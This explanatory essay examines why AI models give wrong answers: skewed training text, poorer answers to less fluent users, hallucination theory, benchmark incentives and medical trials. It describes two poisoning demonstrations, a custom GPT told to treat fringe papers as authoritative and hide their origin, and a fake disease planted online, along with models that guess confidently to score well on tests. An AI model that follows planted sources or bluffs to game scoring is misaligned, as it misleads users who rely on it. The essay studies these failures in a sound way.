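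Questions about customs are harder still, because there is often no fact to check an answer against. Customs in Lagos, Osaka and Ohio differ on how much to give at a funeral and whether a grown son owes his parents part of his wages. If most of the training text comes from one of these places, its custom is likely to become the default answer. Collins and colleagues point out that everyday talk on the internet, unlike technical writing, is nearly as often disreputable as respectable. Developers therefore have to correct models after training to fit acceptable social values, and somebody has to decide which values are acceptable. A user can reduce the problem by saying where she lives, if the model has learned enough about that place.

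### Who is asking

Two people can ask the same question and get answers of different quality. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) compared models' answers to users who differed in education, English proficiency and country of origin. All the models did somewhat worse for users with less education or weaker English, and worst for those with both. Being from outside the United States mattered much less for well-educated users. Anthropic's Claude also withheld information more often from less educated users.

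Those models are now old, and few people mention their schooling when they ask about a rash. But the way people write still reveals a good deal about them. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) rewrote real requests for writing help into 190,911 versions of varying fluency and gave them to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models mirrored weaker vocabulary and style in their answers, though not spelling mistakes, and they answered the least fluent requests substantially worse than the most fluent.

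This matters to a tenant drafting a letter to her landlord in her second language. She needs better English than her own, and an assistant that mirrors her style gives her less of it. Anthropic's finding that simply written prompts get simply written answers therefore looks less benign. The requests all concerned writing, however, so the result doesn't show that a medical question in broken English gets a less accurate answer.

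Nobody has established why models give less accurate answers to less educated users. Clumsy questions on the web may attract poorer replies, which a model then learns to imitate. The 2024 study suggests that human raters may have unintentionally rewarded less accurate answers to these users. Whatever the cause, the problem is probably easier to fix than errors about rare facts, because the model can evidently produce the better answer when somebody else asks.

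### Ten fringe papers in a custom assistant

Whoever controls what an assistant retrieves can change its answers without training a model. Collins and colleagues showed this with two subjects in physics, the fine structure constant and gravitational waves. The constant, about 1/137, measures the strength of the electromagnetic force, and no accepted theory explains its value. Gravitational waves are ripples in spacetime, and the LIGO detectors first recorded them in 2015.

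For each subject, physicists on the team spent about ten hours choosing ten papers from viXra, a repository for alternative theories. Qualified scientists write many of the papers there, in the usual scientific style. The team loaded each set into a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that users can set up with their own documents and instructions. The team instructed it to treat the ten papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. The underlying model, GPT-5.1, did not change.

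Two physicists then marked the answers out of ten. The standard version scored between 6 and 10 on every question, and the fringe versions between 0 and 2. One question was whether the fine structure constant can be expressed through the Madelung constant, a number that describes the electrical forces in a crystal. The standard version correctly answered that there was no known relationship, while the fringe version gave an exact formula. The errors were less obvious in the answer on gravitational waves. The fringe version treated LIGO's signals as real but described them as disturbances in the vacuum rather than in spacetime. Team members who were not physicists could not have told which version was wrong without help.

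The instructions may have shaped the answers as much as the papers did. Collins and colleagues did not report a version that had the papers but no instruction to trust them, so the two effects cannot be separated. The physicists who marked the answers had also helped choose the papers and write the questions, though favouritism is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Collins and colleagues call the work a demonstration and say there is no reason to think anyone would currently encounter such an assistant. But the method is ordinary. An insurer that offers its customers an assistant also chooses documents and writes instructions that the customers do not see.

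### A disease that did not exist

In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, describes planting sources about a made-up disease on the open web. She wanted to show her students how a language model could turn a loose mention of a condition into a full-blown disease. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts about "bixonimania", soreness and darkening around the eyes supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Two preprints, papers posted online before peer review, followed in late April and early May.

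The preprints contained many signs that they were fake. The lead author's name meant "the Lying Loser", and his listed university does not exist. The text stated that the entire paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. Osmanovic Thunström expected some filter, human or otherwise, to catch these signs, but none did.

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that too much blue light caused it. Some of the questions put to the assistants used the invented name, and others asked about discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the assistant first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania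 after she had ruled out the alternatives and mentioned long hours at a screen.

She uses the case to explain how crawled web pages become training data. The earliest answers seem more likely to have come from retrieval, since developers could hardly have trained and released new models within weeks of the first blog post, whereas an assistant with web search could find it at once. The difference matters because an error from retrieval can disappear as soon as the page is removed, while one from training may last until the next model.

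The disease then appeared in Cureus, a peer-reviewed medical journal. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes and described bixonimania, with a reference, as "an emerging form" of that real condition. The journal retracted the paper in March 2026. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made the disease look better established to language models. After *Nature* reported the hoax in April 2026, several assistants began to give corrected answers, presumably because plenty of text now described the disease as fake.

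People who searched the web for "bixonimania" in 2024 would have found the same blog posts and preprints, but anyone who opened a preprint might have noticed that it mentioned the Starship Enterprise. An assistant's summary leaves out such clues, as well as the odd layouts and strange journal names that make readers suspicious. It is unclear how much harm this does, because nobody counted how often assistants brought up the disease with people who had never heard of it.

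### Why most answers still follow the mainstream

Both cases depended on unusual conditions. The custom GPT was instructed to ignore mainstream physics, and no existing literature contradicted bixonimania because the word was new. Ordinarily, answers stay orthodox because mainstream views dominate technical text. The uncustomized model's marks in the physics experiment are evidence of this.

That is a strong argument against the fear that assistants will spread crank theories in ordinary use. It is weaker where commercial text outnumbers professional text. Banchhor and colleagues, whose paper is a doubtful source on other points, contrast roughly 100 indexed articles on dark circles with 150 million search results for treatments, many of which are presumably promotional. Developers can give journals and universities more weight than shops, but academic sources can be faked. Osmanovic Thunström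 invented a university because she expected models to favour academic sources.

Training on mainstream text also helps little with a question that nobody has written about. Collins and colleagues asked a set of models to write up an imaginary LIGO detection of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10. Only one or two noticed that a neutron star cannot be that heavy, and none noticed that LIGO could not have detected such a pair. The test is a little unfair, because the request presented the discovery as a fact and asked only for a paper about it, but a gravitational-wave physicist would have seen the problems immediately.

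A mainstream view can itself be lopsided. In the invented example, the 83 per cent success rate is the mainstream figure, backed by every published source.

### What wider data, licensing and retrieval can repair

Collecting more web text gives models only limited help with rare facts, because it mostly adds more about well-known subjects such as Dante. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training sets and found that facts rare in one were usually rare in the others. The rank correlations between the sets ran from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 would mean that they ordered the facts identically from rare to common. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the improvement was so slow that Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to handle them well, several thousand times as many as BLOOM had. Later models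 have improved in ways that this 2022 estimate did not anticipate, but the tests on rivers and disasters show that they still have trouble with rare facts.

Licensing can add text that crawlers cannot reach, such as subscription journals, legal commentaries and local newspapers. A licensed guide to the tenant's jurisdiction could be more useful to her than another billion web pages. But the legal pressure behind licensing can also make answers less informative. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) presents a method for reducing copyright risk by keeping a large model's output close to that of a much smaller, safer model. The small model has learned few uncommon facts, so the method may suppress true statements about obscure subjects along with copied passages. When the researchers loosened the constraint, accuracy recovered quickly for frequently mentioned people but slowly for rarely mentioned ones.

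Retrieval helps most with rare facts, because one good document can replace the thousands a model would otherwise need to see in training. Kandpal and colleagues found that it greatly reduced how much accuracy depended on a fact's frequency in the training text, though a mild dependence remained. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) describes a system in which one program searches the model's own training text, a second checks that the documents are relevant, and a third writes the answer. The system did significantly better on questions where the model had seen only a few relevant documents. It also beat a version that used outside sources, so part of the trouble with rare facts is that models fail to recall text they have already seen.

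But retrieval still involves selection, because somebody chooses which documents go into the collection and software ranks them. If the assistant retrieved all 30 published cases of the treatment, it would still give the patient the 83 per cent figure, but with references.

An assistant can't correct that figure from published reports alone. For clinical trials, public registries supply part of the missing information, because researchers list a trial there before they know its result. Anyone can then compare the registered trials with the published ones. An assistant that searched a registry could warn the patient that most of the results were missing, even if it could not say what they were. Nobody keeps a registry of home remedies or of attempts to persuade a landlord, so on those subjects an assistant has only the stories that people chose to write down.

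## Why models give false answers, and how often

Models would still make things up even if the written record were complete and accurate. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three assistants what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the assistants said it didn't know.

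The paper appeared in *Nature* after an earlier version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, began circulating in September 2025. It argues that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, makes some errors unavoidable even if the text contains no mistakes. Later training could remove many of these errors, but developers judge their models by tests that reward guessing. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which gives them some interest in blaming the tests, though it has no bearing on the proofs.

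### Why errors begin in the first stage of training

Kalai and colleagues prove that if a model would do badly at judging whether statements contain falsehoods, it must also produce some falsehoods when it writes.

The proof uses the language model to classify statements as valid or wrong. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are plausible errors chosen at random. The model gives every piece of text a probability, so we can count any statement whose probability is above a threshold as valid and the rest as errors. Kalai and colleagues set the threshold at 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of plausible errors.

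The errors share half the test equally, so each false statement makes up 1/(2*E*) of the test. If a false statement passes, the model gave it a probability above 1/*E*, so the model would write it more than twice as often as it comes up in the test.

Now suppose that some valid statements fail, and that they account for 20 per cent of the training text, which is 10 per cent of the test. A model whose output resembles its training text will also take about 20 per cent of its output from below the threshold. False statements vastly outnumber true ones there, so nearly all of that 20 per cent will be false. Either way, errors in writing are at least about twice as common as errors in marking:

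error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in marking − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Here *V* is the number of valid statements, and *δ* measures how far the model is from calibration. In this proof, a calibrated model gives the statements above the threshold the same total probability as the training text does. Both corrections are usually small, the first because wrong statements outnumber valid ones (there are 364 wrong birthdays for every right one), and the second because training a model to predict text pushes it towards calibration. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate, but it would be useless at predicting text. The theorem therefore applies to a model that has just finished the first stage of training, but it need not hold after later training.

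### Facts that appear only once

Spelling is easy to mark as right or wrong because it follows patterns that a model can learn from millions of examples. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can only guess it. A method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 estimates how many birthdays the training text leaves out.

Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species she has seen only once. Turing's method gives a chance of about 20 per cent that her next sighting will be a new species. The number of species seen only once indicates how many remain unseen. If nearly every species in her notebook appeared many times, she could be fairly sure that she had seen most of the species in the area.

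The same applies to birthdays. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues show that the model should hallucinate on at least about 20 per cent of birthdays. The errors need not concern the people whose birthdays appeared once, because their share is only used to estimate how many birthdays are missing from the text. Adding many "I don't know" responses to the training text does not remove the effect. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get close to this minimum. They report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the relationship between facts that appear once and hallucinations.

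The theory explains why models rarely get a capital city wrong but often get an obscure person's date of death wrong, since the obituary may appear only once in the training data. This fits the previous section's evidence on rare facts. The theory explains invented references less well, because a published paper usually appears in several places, such as its author's web page and other papers' bibliographies. Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to the model itself, which stores titles less reliably than a database would. Mistakes in counting the letters of a word have a similar cause, because models process text in fragments rather than letter by letter.

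### How tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Because a guess may be right, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 21 per cent correctly and 77 per cent wrongly, and hardly ever abstained. GPT-5-mini answered 16 per cent correctly and 21 per cent wrongly, and abstained on the rest. The older model is better by accuracy alone, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

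Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods and to decide which models to release, so models can keep guessing even if nobody wants them to. Only one of the ten prominent tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. That test, WildBench, gave very little, and its marking scheme could rank "I don't know" below an answer judged fair despite factual errors.

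### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

School examiners have long discouraged guessing by taking marks off for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a number between 0 and 1. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect this many points from answering:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering is worthwhile if this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*, so answering becomes worthwhile once confidence exceeds *t*.

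If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80 per cent sure would score an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points, by answering, so it should answer. At 70 per cent, the average would be 0.7 − 0.3 × 3, or −0.2 points, so it should abstain. If wrong answers carry no penalty, *t* is 0 and any guess is worth making.

This is the same rule used to decide when an imperfect answer is good enough, with the gain from a right answer set at 1. The man with chest pain, for whom a wrong answer did 99 times as much harm as a right one did good, needs a *t* of 0.99. Someone who wants the name of a half-remembered film can accept a *t* close to zero. No single penalty suits both, so Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each test question, which they call an open rubric. The model can then guess only when guessing is harmless.

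### The SimpleQA experiment

To find out whether tests discourage honesty in practice, Kalai and colleagues added a simple check to four leading models of early 2026. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table shows the average score per question under ordinary marking and under marking that deducts a point for each wrong answer.

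| Model | Accuracy without check | Accuracy with check | One-point penalty, without check | One-point penalty, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44 in 100 to 14, but it also cut right answers by 7. Most users would probably accept that trade, but a developer who wanted to top an accuracy table would have to leave the check out. When the questions stated the penalty, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero.

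The result at zero penalty is less impressive than it sounds, because abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. More importantly, they did not train any model in the experiment. It shows that a useful technique loses points under accuracy scoring, but not how much models would improve if the popular tests changed. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state how sure they want an assistant to be. A model that abstains well when given the penalty might therefore still abstain too much or too little for a tenant who doesn't mention what is at stake.

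At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than they would have scored by never answering.

### Objections and other causes

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that better incentives can make a model guess less often but cannot ground it in facts. It argues that a model only continues text according to statistical regularities, so it cannot detect that a fact is missing. That conclusion is too strong, because a model can abstain if it has a usable signal of likely error, whether or not it understands anything. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models judged fairly well whether their own answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions were right. In the SimpleQA experiment, models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception. The negative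 scores show that the signal was still poor.

*The System Hallucination Scale* also describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says a model can always avoid hallucinating by abstaining, but it defines hallucination differently. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch between the model's output and the correct one, which would include replying "I don't know" to a question that has an answer. For a user, that reply is clearly a lesser failure than a false answer.

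Training on human ratings may be another cause. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so models learn to sound confident. Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Yet Kalai and colleagues list training on human feedback among methods that have reduced hallucination, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes its effect as still debated. The effect probably depends on whether raters check the facts.

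*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate them experimentally. It compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer, which could separate the two causes. A model can recall about equally little in both cases, but the honest reply differs. The distinction matters in practice because better incentives can only turn a wrong answer into "I don't know", while a right answer requires more knowledge, from training or retrieval.

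### "Hallucination" or "bullshit"

Some philosophers think "hallucination" is the wrong word for a model's false statements, because hallucinating means perceiving something that isn't there, and a language model perceives nothing. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater prefer "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used for speech that is indifferent to truth, unlike a lie, which is meant to hide it. They argue that a model produces true and false statements in the same way, so calling only the false ones hallucinations wrongly suggests a malfunction. Others favour "confabulation", the clinical term for filling gaps in memory without intending to deceive.

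"Bullshit" describes a model fairly well after only the first stage of training, which rewards likely text whether or not it is true. The term fits less well once later training has taught the model to decline to answer mainly when it would have been wrong. The model's behaviour then depends partly on what is true, even if it has no concern for truth. "Hallucination", by contrast, is too broad, because it also covers errors that a model repeats from its sources. The assistants that described bixonimania, a made-up eye disease, were often repeating what they had found on the web, and correcting that web page would have helped more than a better-calibrated model.

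Researchers also disagree about what counts as a hallucination, and this affects published rates more than their choice of word does. Some count every wrong answer, some count only invented facts, and others count only statements that contradict a document the model was given.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

One widely used test does deduct points for errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which was built by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. An AI program wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models answer from memory, without search, and are told to answer only if they are confident. Another model marks each answer as correct,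 partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

The test reports three measures:

- **Accuracy** is the percentage of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- **Net score** is the percentage it answers correctly minus the percentage it answers incorrectly. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that never answers scores 0.
- **Hallucination rate** is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, which includes partial answers and abstentions.

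The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one, so a model that rarely lacks the answer can have a high rate and still be reliable. Suppose one model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, another answers 80 correctly, and each gives 10 wrong answers. A user would see the same number of errors from both, but their hallucination rates would be 17 per cent (10/60) and 50 per cent (10/20).

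The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, which sets *t* at 0.5. This penalty is better than none, but far too lenient for a question about drug doses. When the test began in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth out of 36. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 had one of the two highest accuracies, 39 per cent, but gave a wrong answer to 81 per cent of the questions it did not get right.

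Models have improved much since then. By March 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with a net score of 33. In October the company dropped the questions that had become too easy, leaving a harder set of 3,000 called v1.1. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Gemini 4 Carbon a net score of 54 on this harder set.

Artificial Analysis now also penalises errors in its main ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, where accuracy on this test has a weight of 10 per cent and avoiding hallucination 5 per cent. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company attributes part of Google's rise in the ranking to fewer hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues would expect this improvement from a test that penalises errors, although better training methods could have produced it without such a test.

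### Two good models for different users

In the autumn 2026 results, two strong models behaved very differently when unsure. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, with 68 per cent of its answers right and 22 per cent wrong. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives its net score of 46. In the remaining 10 per cent of cases, it abstained or was partly right.

Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11 per cent. If it got *c* questions in 100 right, it got 0.11 × (100 − *c*) wrong, and the difference is 54. Solving for *c* gives about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so it abstained or was partly right on roughly 37. Leaving partial answers aside, about 76 per cent of Fable's answers were right, compared with 93 per cent of Carbon's.

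Which is better depends on what an error costs. The table applies the scoring rule to both sets of answers.

| Points lost per wrong answer | Confidence at which answering pays | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 75% | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | 90% | −130 | 18 |

Fable does better than the other model only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 0.54 times the benefit of a right one. The lower rows are somewhat unfair to Fable because the instructions asked for confidence without stating a penalty, and either model might have abstained more if it had been told the penalty.

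A lawyer who looks up every answer anyway may prefer Fable, because its nine extra right answers give her somewhere to start and she will catch most of its mistakes. Carbon suits the tenant with the eviction notice better, because she cannot tell a wrong deadline from a right one. Carbon will leave more of her questions unanswered, and some will stay that way if she has nobody else to ask, but she will know which ones they are. An assistant can also abstain too much. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 per cent, but its net score was outside the top three, so it can have answered at most about 48 questions in 100 correctly.

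Newer models have since overtaken these in general ability. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, Claude Fable 5.2 second and Neon third on its Intelligence Index. Neon's small gain over Carbon came from office tasks, visual reasoning and coding, so it is little evidence of reliability on facts. Google reported that Neon had its lowest hallucination rate yet, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), a Chinese news report, but that rate comes from an internal test and can't usefully be compared with Carbon's 11 per cent.

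### Why published rates differ so much

Reported hallucination rates range from almost zero to well over half. Many of these figures are right, but they measure different things.

Instructions alone can greatly change how often a model gives false answers. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini gave wrong answers to 21 per cent of questions when researchers simply asked them. When they added that only correct answers earned credit and that it should make its best guess, the same model gave wrong answers to 77 per cent, while its accuracy rose only from 16 to 22 per cent.

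Hard recall tests also produce high error rates because their makers remove the questions that models answer easily. Most people ask about well-documented subjects. Suppose 95 per cent of an assistant's everyday questions concern common facts, which it gets wrong 1 per cent of the time, and 5 per cent concern obscure facts, which it gets wrong 30 per cent of the time. Its overall error rate is then about 2.5 per cent. A test made only of the obscure questions would correctly show a rate of 30 per cent, which is the better guide for a person with an unusual problem.

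This kind of error should be rarer when a model summarises a document, because it doesn't need to remember the facts. But what it learned in training can still override the text. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites evidence that models asked whether a passage supports a claim may answer based on whether the claim is familiar from training. An assistant summarising an unusual lease might therefore describe the usual clause instead of the one the tenant signed.

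Search helps with obscure and recent facts, but the answer then depends on what the assistant searches for and finds. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about "MCP" (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting models to software. A model that doesn't recognise the abbreviation may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six chatbots, found that they relied on English-language sources even for questions about news in other languages.

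Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. If an answer makes 20 claims, each with a 98 per cent chance of being right, and errors are independent, about a third of such answers will contain at least one mistake. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36 per cent of four chatbots' answers about elections. Most of the individual claims in those answers may still have been right. The same study found that 90 per cent of election answers failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection", which is a much broader standard.

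### The 57 per cent figure for financial questions

In September 2026 several news outlets reported that AI gets 57 per cent of financial questions wrong. The Chinese finance site 金融界, in *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), took the figure from the *Financial Times*, which took it from Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026). Saturn is a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers. How it marked the answers deserves a close look, because it has a commercial interest in showing that the public should not rely on general-purpose chatbots.

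Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that Saturn put 121 questions on subjects such as pensions, tax and student loans to 18 models, five times each. An answer passed only if it contained every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. By this standard, the 17 models still in service passed 43 per cent of the time. Their pass rate was 54 per cent on the easiest questions, which needed no calculation, and 12 per cent on the hard ones, which combined several tax rules.

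Such marking can fail answers that are mostly right. If a question has ten required items and a model gets each of them right 92 per cent of the time, it will get all ten right only 43 per cent of the time, the same as Saturn's average. The pattern of failures is consistent with this, since 37 per cent were incomplete in ways that the other categories did not cover and another 18 per cent left out a required figure, limit or deadline. Saturn attributed 6.1 per cent of failures to invented rules and 2.3 per cent to outdated guidance. Since 57 per cent of answers failed, those shares amount to about 3.5 and 1.3 per cent of all answers.

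The figure is better described as "57 per cent incomplete or wrong", because "57 per cent wrong" could mislead people into thinking of made-up facts. Omissions can still be serious, since a user who gets a perfect explanation of a tax allowance but isn't told the deadline may lose the whole allowance. Invented rules matter even at 3.5 per cent when people would be glad to believe them. One model stated that borrowers could stop repaying their student loans by moving abroad. Another, Claude Haiku 4.5, explained a pension rule wrongly, which could have left a user with a £17,500 tax charge.

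A model that has little knowledge and often abstains will do fairly well on a test that penalises invented answers, but very badly if the test penalises omissions. Haiku 4.5, for example, had one of the lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience in November 2025, 26 per cent, because it often abstained. In Saturn's test it failed 82 per cent of the time, the worst result among the free models.

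The best performer in Saturn's test, Claude Opus 5, failed 39 per cent of the time, and stronger models have come out since. Free models failed 63 per cent of the time and paid ones 49 per cent, so people who can't afford an adviser are also likely to get the weaker answers. But few of them are replacing an adviser with AI, since only about 9 per cent of British adults take regulated financial advice, according to 金融界. For most of the rest, the fair comparison is with a web search, a relative or a guess, and the 57 per cent figure doesn't measure how often those would have passed Saturn's test.

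## What happens when the public asks for medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom assessed medical cases using either an AI assistant or the sources they would normally use. People with an assistant were no better than the others at choosing what to do, and worse at working out what might be wrong. Yet the same models almost always named a relevant condition when the researchers gave them the cases directly.

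### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten cases about illnesses that begin at home, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They revised each case until they agreed on the right level of care: self-care, a routine appointment, an urgent appointment, an emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each case might suggest. The cases also included irrelevant details about habits and medical history, because real patients also have to work out which details matter.

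Bean and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, ran the trial between August and October 2024. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each consulted one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which can search the web), without knowing which it was. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Most chose a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Everyone then chose a level of care and listed the conditions behind the choice. An answer counted as correct if at least one condition was on the doctors' list. Each group supplied 600 answers.

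| Model | Relevant condition: model alone | Relevant condition: mentioned in conversation | Relevant condition: participant's final answer | Right level of care: model alone | Right level of care: participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% | 64.7% | under 44.2% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% | 48.8% | under 44.2% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% | 55.5% | under 44.2% |

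The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with assistants. Fewer than 34.5 per cent of the people with assistants named one, so the control group's share can't have been much above 48 per cent. The control group also more often named a serious condition that a doctor would want to rule out.

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care. About 43 per cent of all answers were right, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were.

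Reports of the trial usually contrast the models' 95 per cent success at identifying conditions with the participants' 35 per cent. But for somebody who feels ill at home, choosing the right level of care probably matters more than naming the condition, and the models alone did that only 56 per cent of the time on average. If every participant had received and followed the answer the model gave when tested alone, about 13 more people in 100 would have chosen correctly. With Llama 3, the gain would have been about 6 in 100.

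### Where the right answers disappeared

In about 29 of every 100 cases, GPT-4o would have named a relevant condition from the full text but never mentioned one in the conversation. In at least 31 more, it mentioned one but the person left it out of their final answer. Even if every correct final answer came from the assistant, only about half of the people who saw a relevant condition wrote it down.

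Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else. A doctor would have asked about the missing symptoms, because knowing what to ask is part of medical expertise. In the trial, participants without that expertise largely had to work out for themselves which symptoms to mention.

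The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the participant provided more detail. In two others, it focused on an unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". A model gave one participant part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

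The second loss came when participants chose among the suggestions. The assistants' replies included 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34 per cent of these were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7 per cent were correct, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked at random. They faced a version of Goldman's problem of the novice and the experts, except that the competing claims all came from one source. Two participants seem to have judged the assistant as they would a person, and one of them remarked that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

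Common ways of testing medical models would have missed this. For some of the ten cases, models scored above 80 per cent on matching multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, while the people using them scored below 20 per cent on the case itself. Bean and colleagues also repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time, and they did poorly on different cases than people did. *AI medical chatbots* (Salisbury, 2026), in *The BMJ*, compares the result to a drug that works in a test tube but fails in patients.

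### How far the result carries

Nobody in the trial was ill. The researchers paid participants £2.25 to imagine symptoms they had read about. A person with a real headache might try harder, or be too frightened to think clearly. A real patient can also answer questions a written case doesn't cover, such as whether the pain gets worse when she bends over. It is hard to tell whether these differences made the assistants look better or worse than they would in ordinary use.

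The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and the participants, because listing more conditions gives more chances of a match and participants listed few. But it doesn't explain why participants with assistants did worse than the control group, since the researchers scored both groups the same way.

The control group had an unusually good alternative in the NHS website, which is free, written for the public and organised by symptom and condition. The ten cases were about common illnesses that it covers. The assistants might have compared better with the usual sources in a country without such a website, or on a rare disease that a person would not know how to look up.

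All three models are also old now. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether the people using them would also do better. Better models could ask more questions and give more consistent advice. But a model's medical knowledge has less effect on whether people can pick the right suggestion from a list.

### When the assistant asks the questions

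An assistant that interviews its users could reduce the first loss. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers that ran from June 2025 to April 2026, randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to one of five versions of an assistant. One version let users describe their symptoms as they liked, as most consumer assistants do. The other four asked for more information before settling on a diagnosis, using either the standard questions that medical students learn or questions the model chose.

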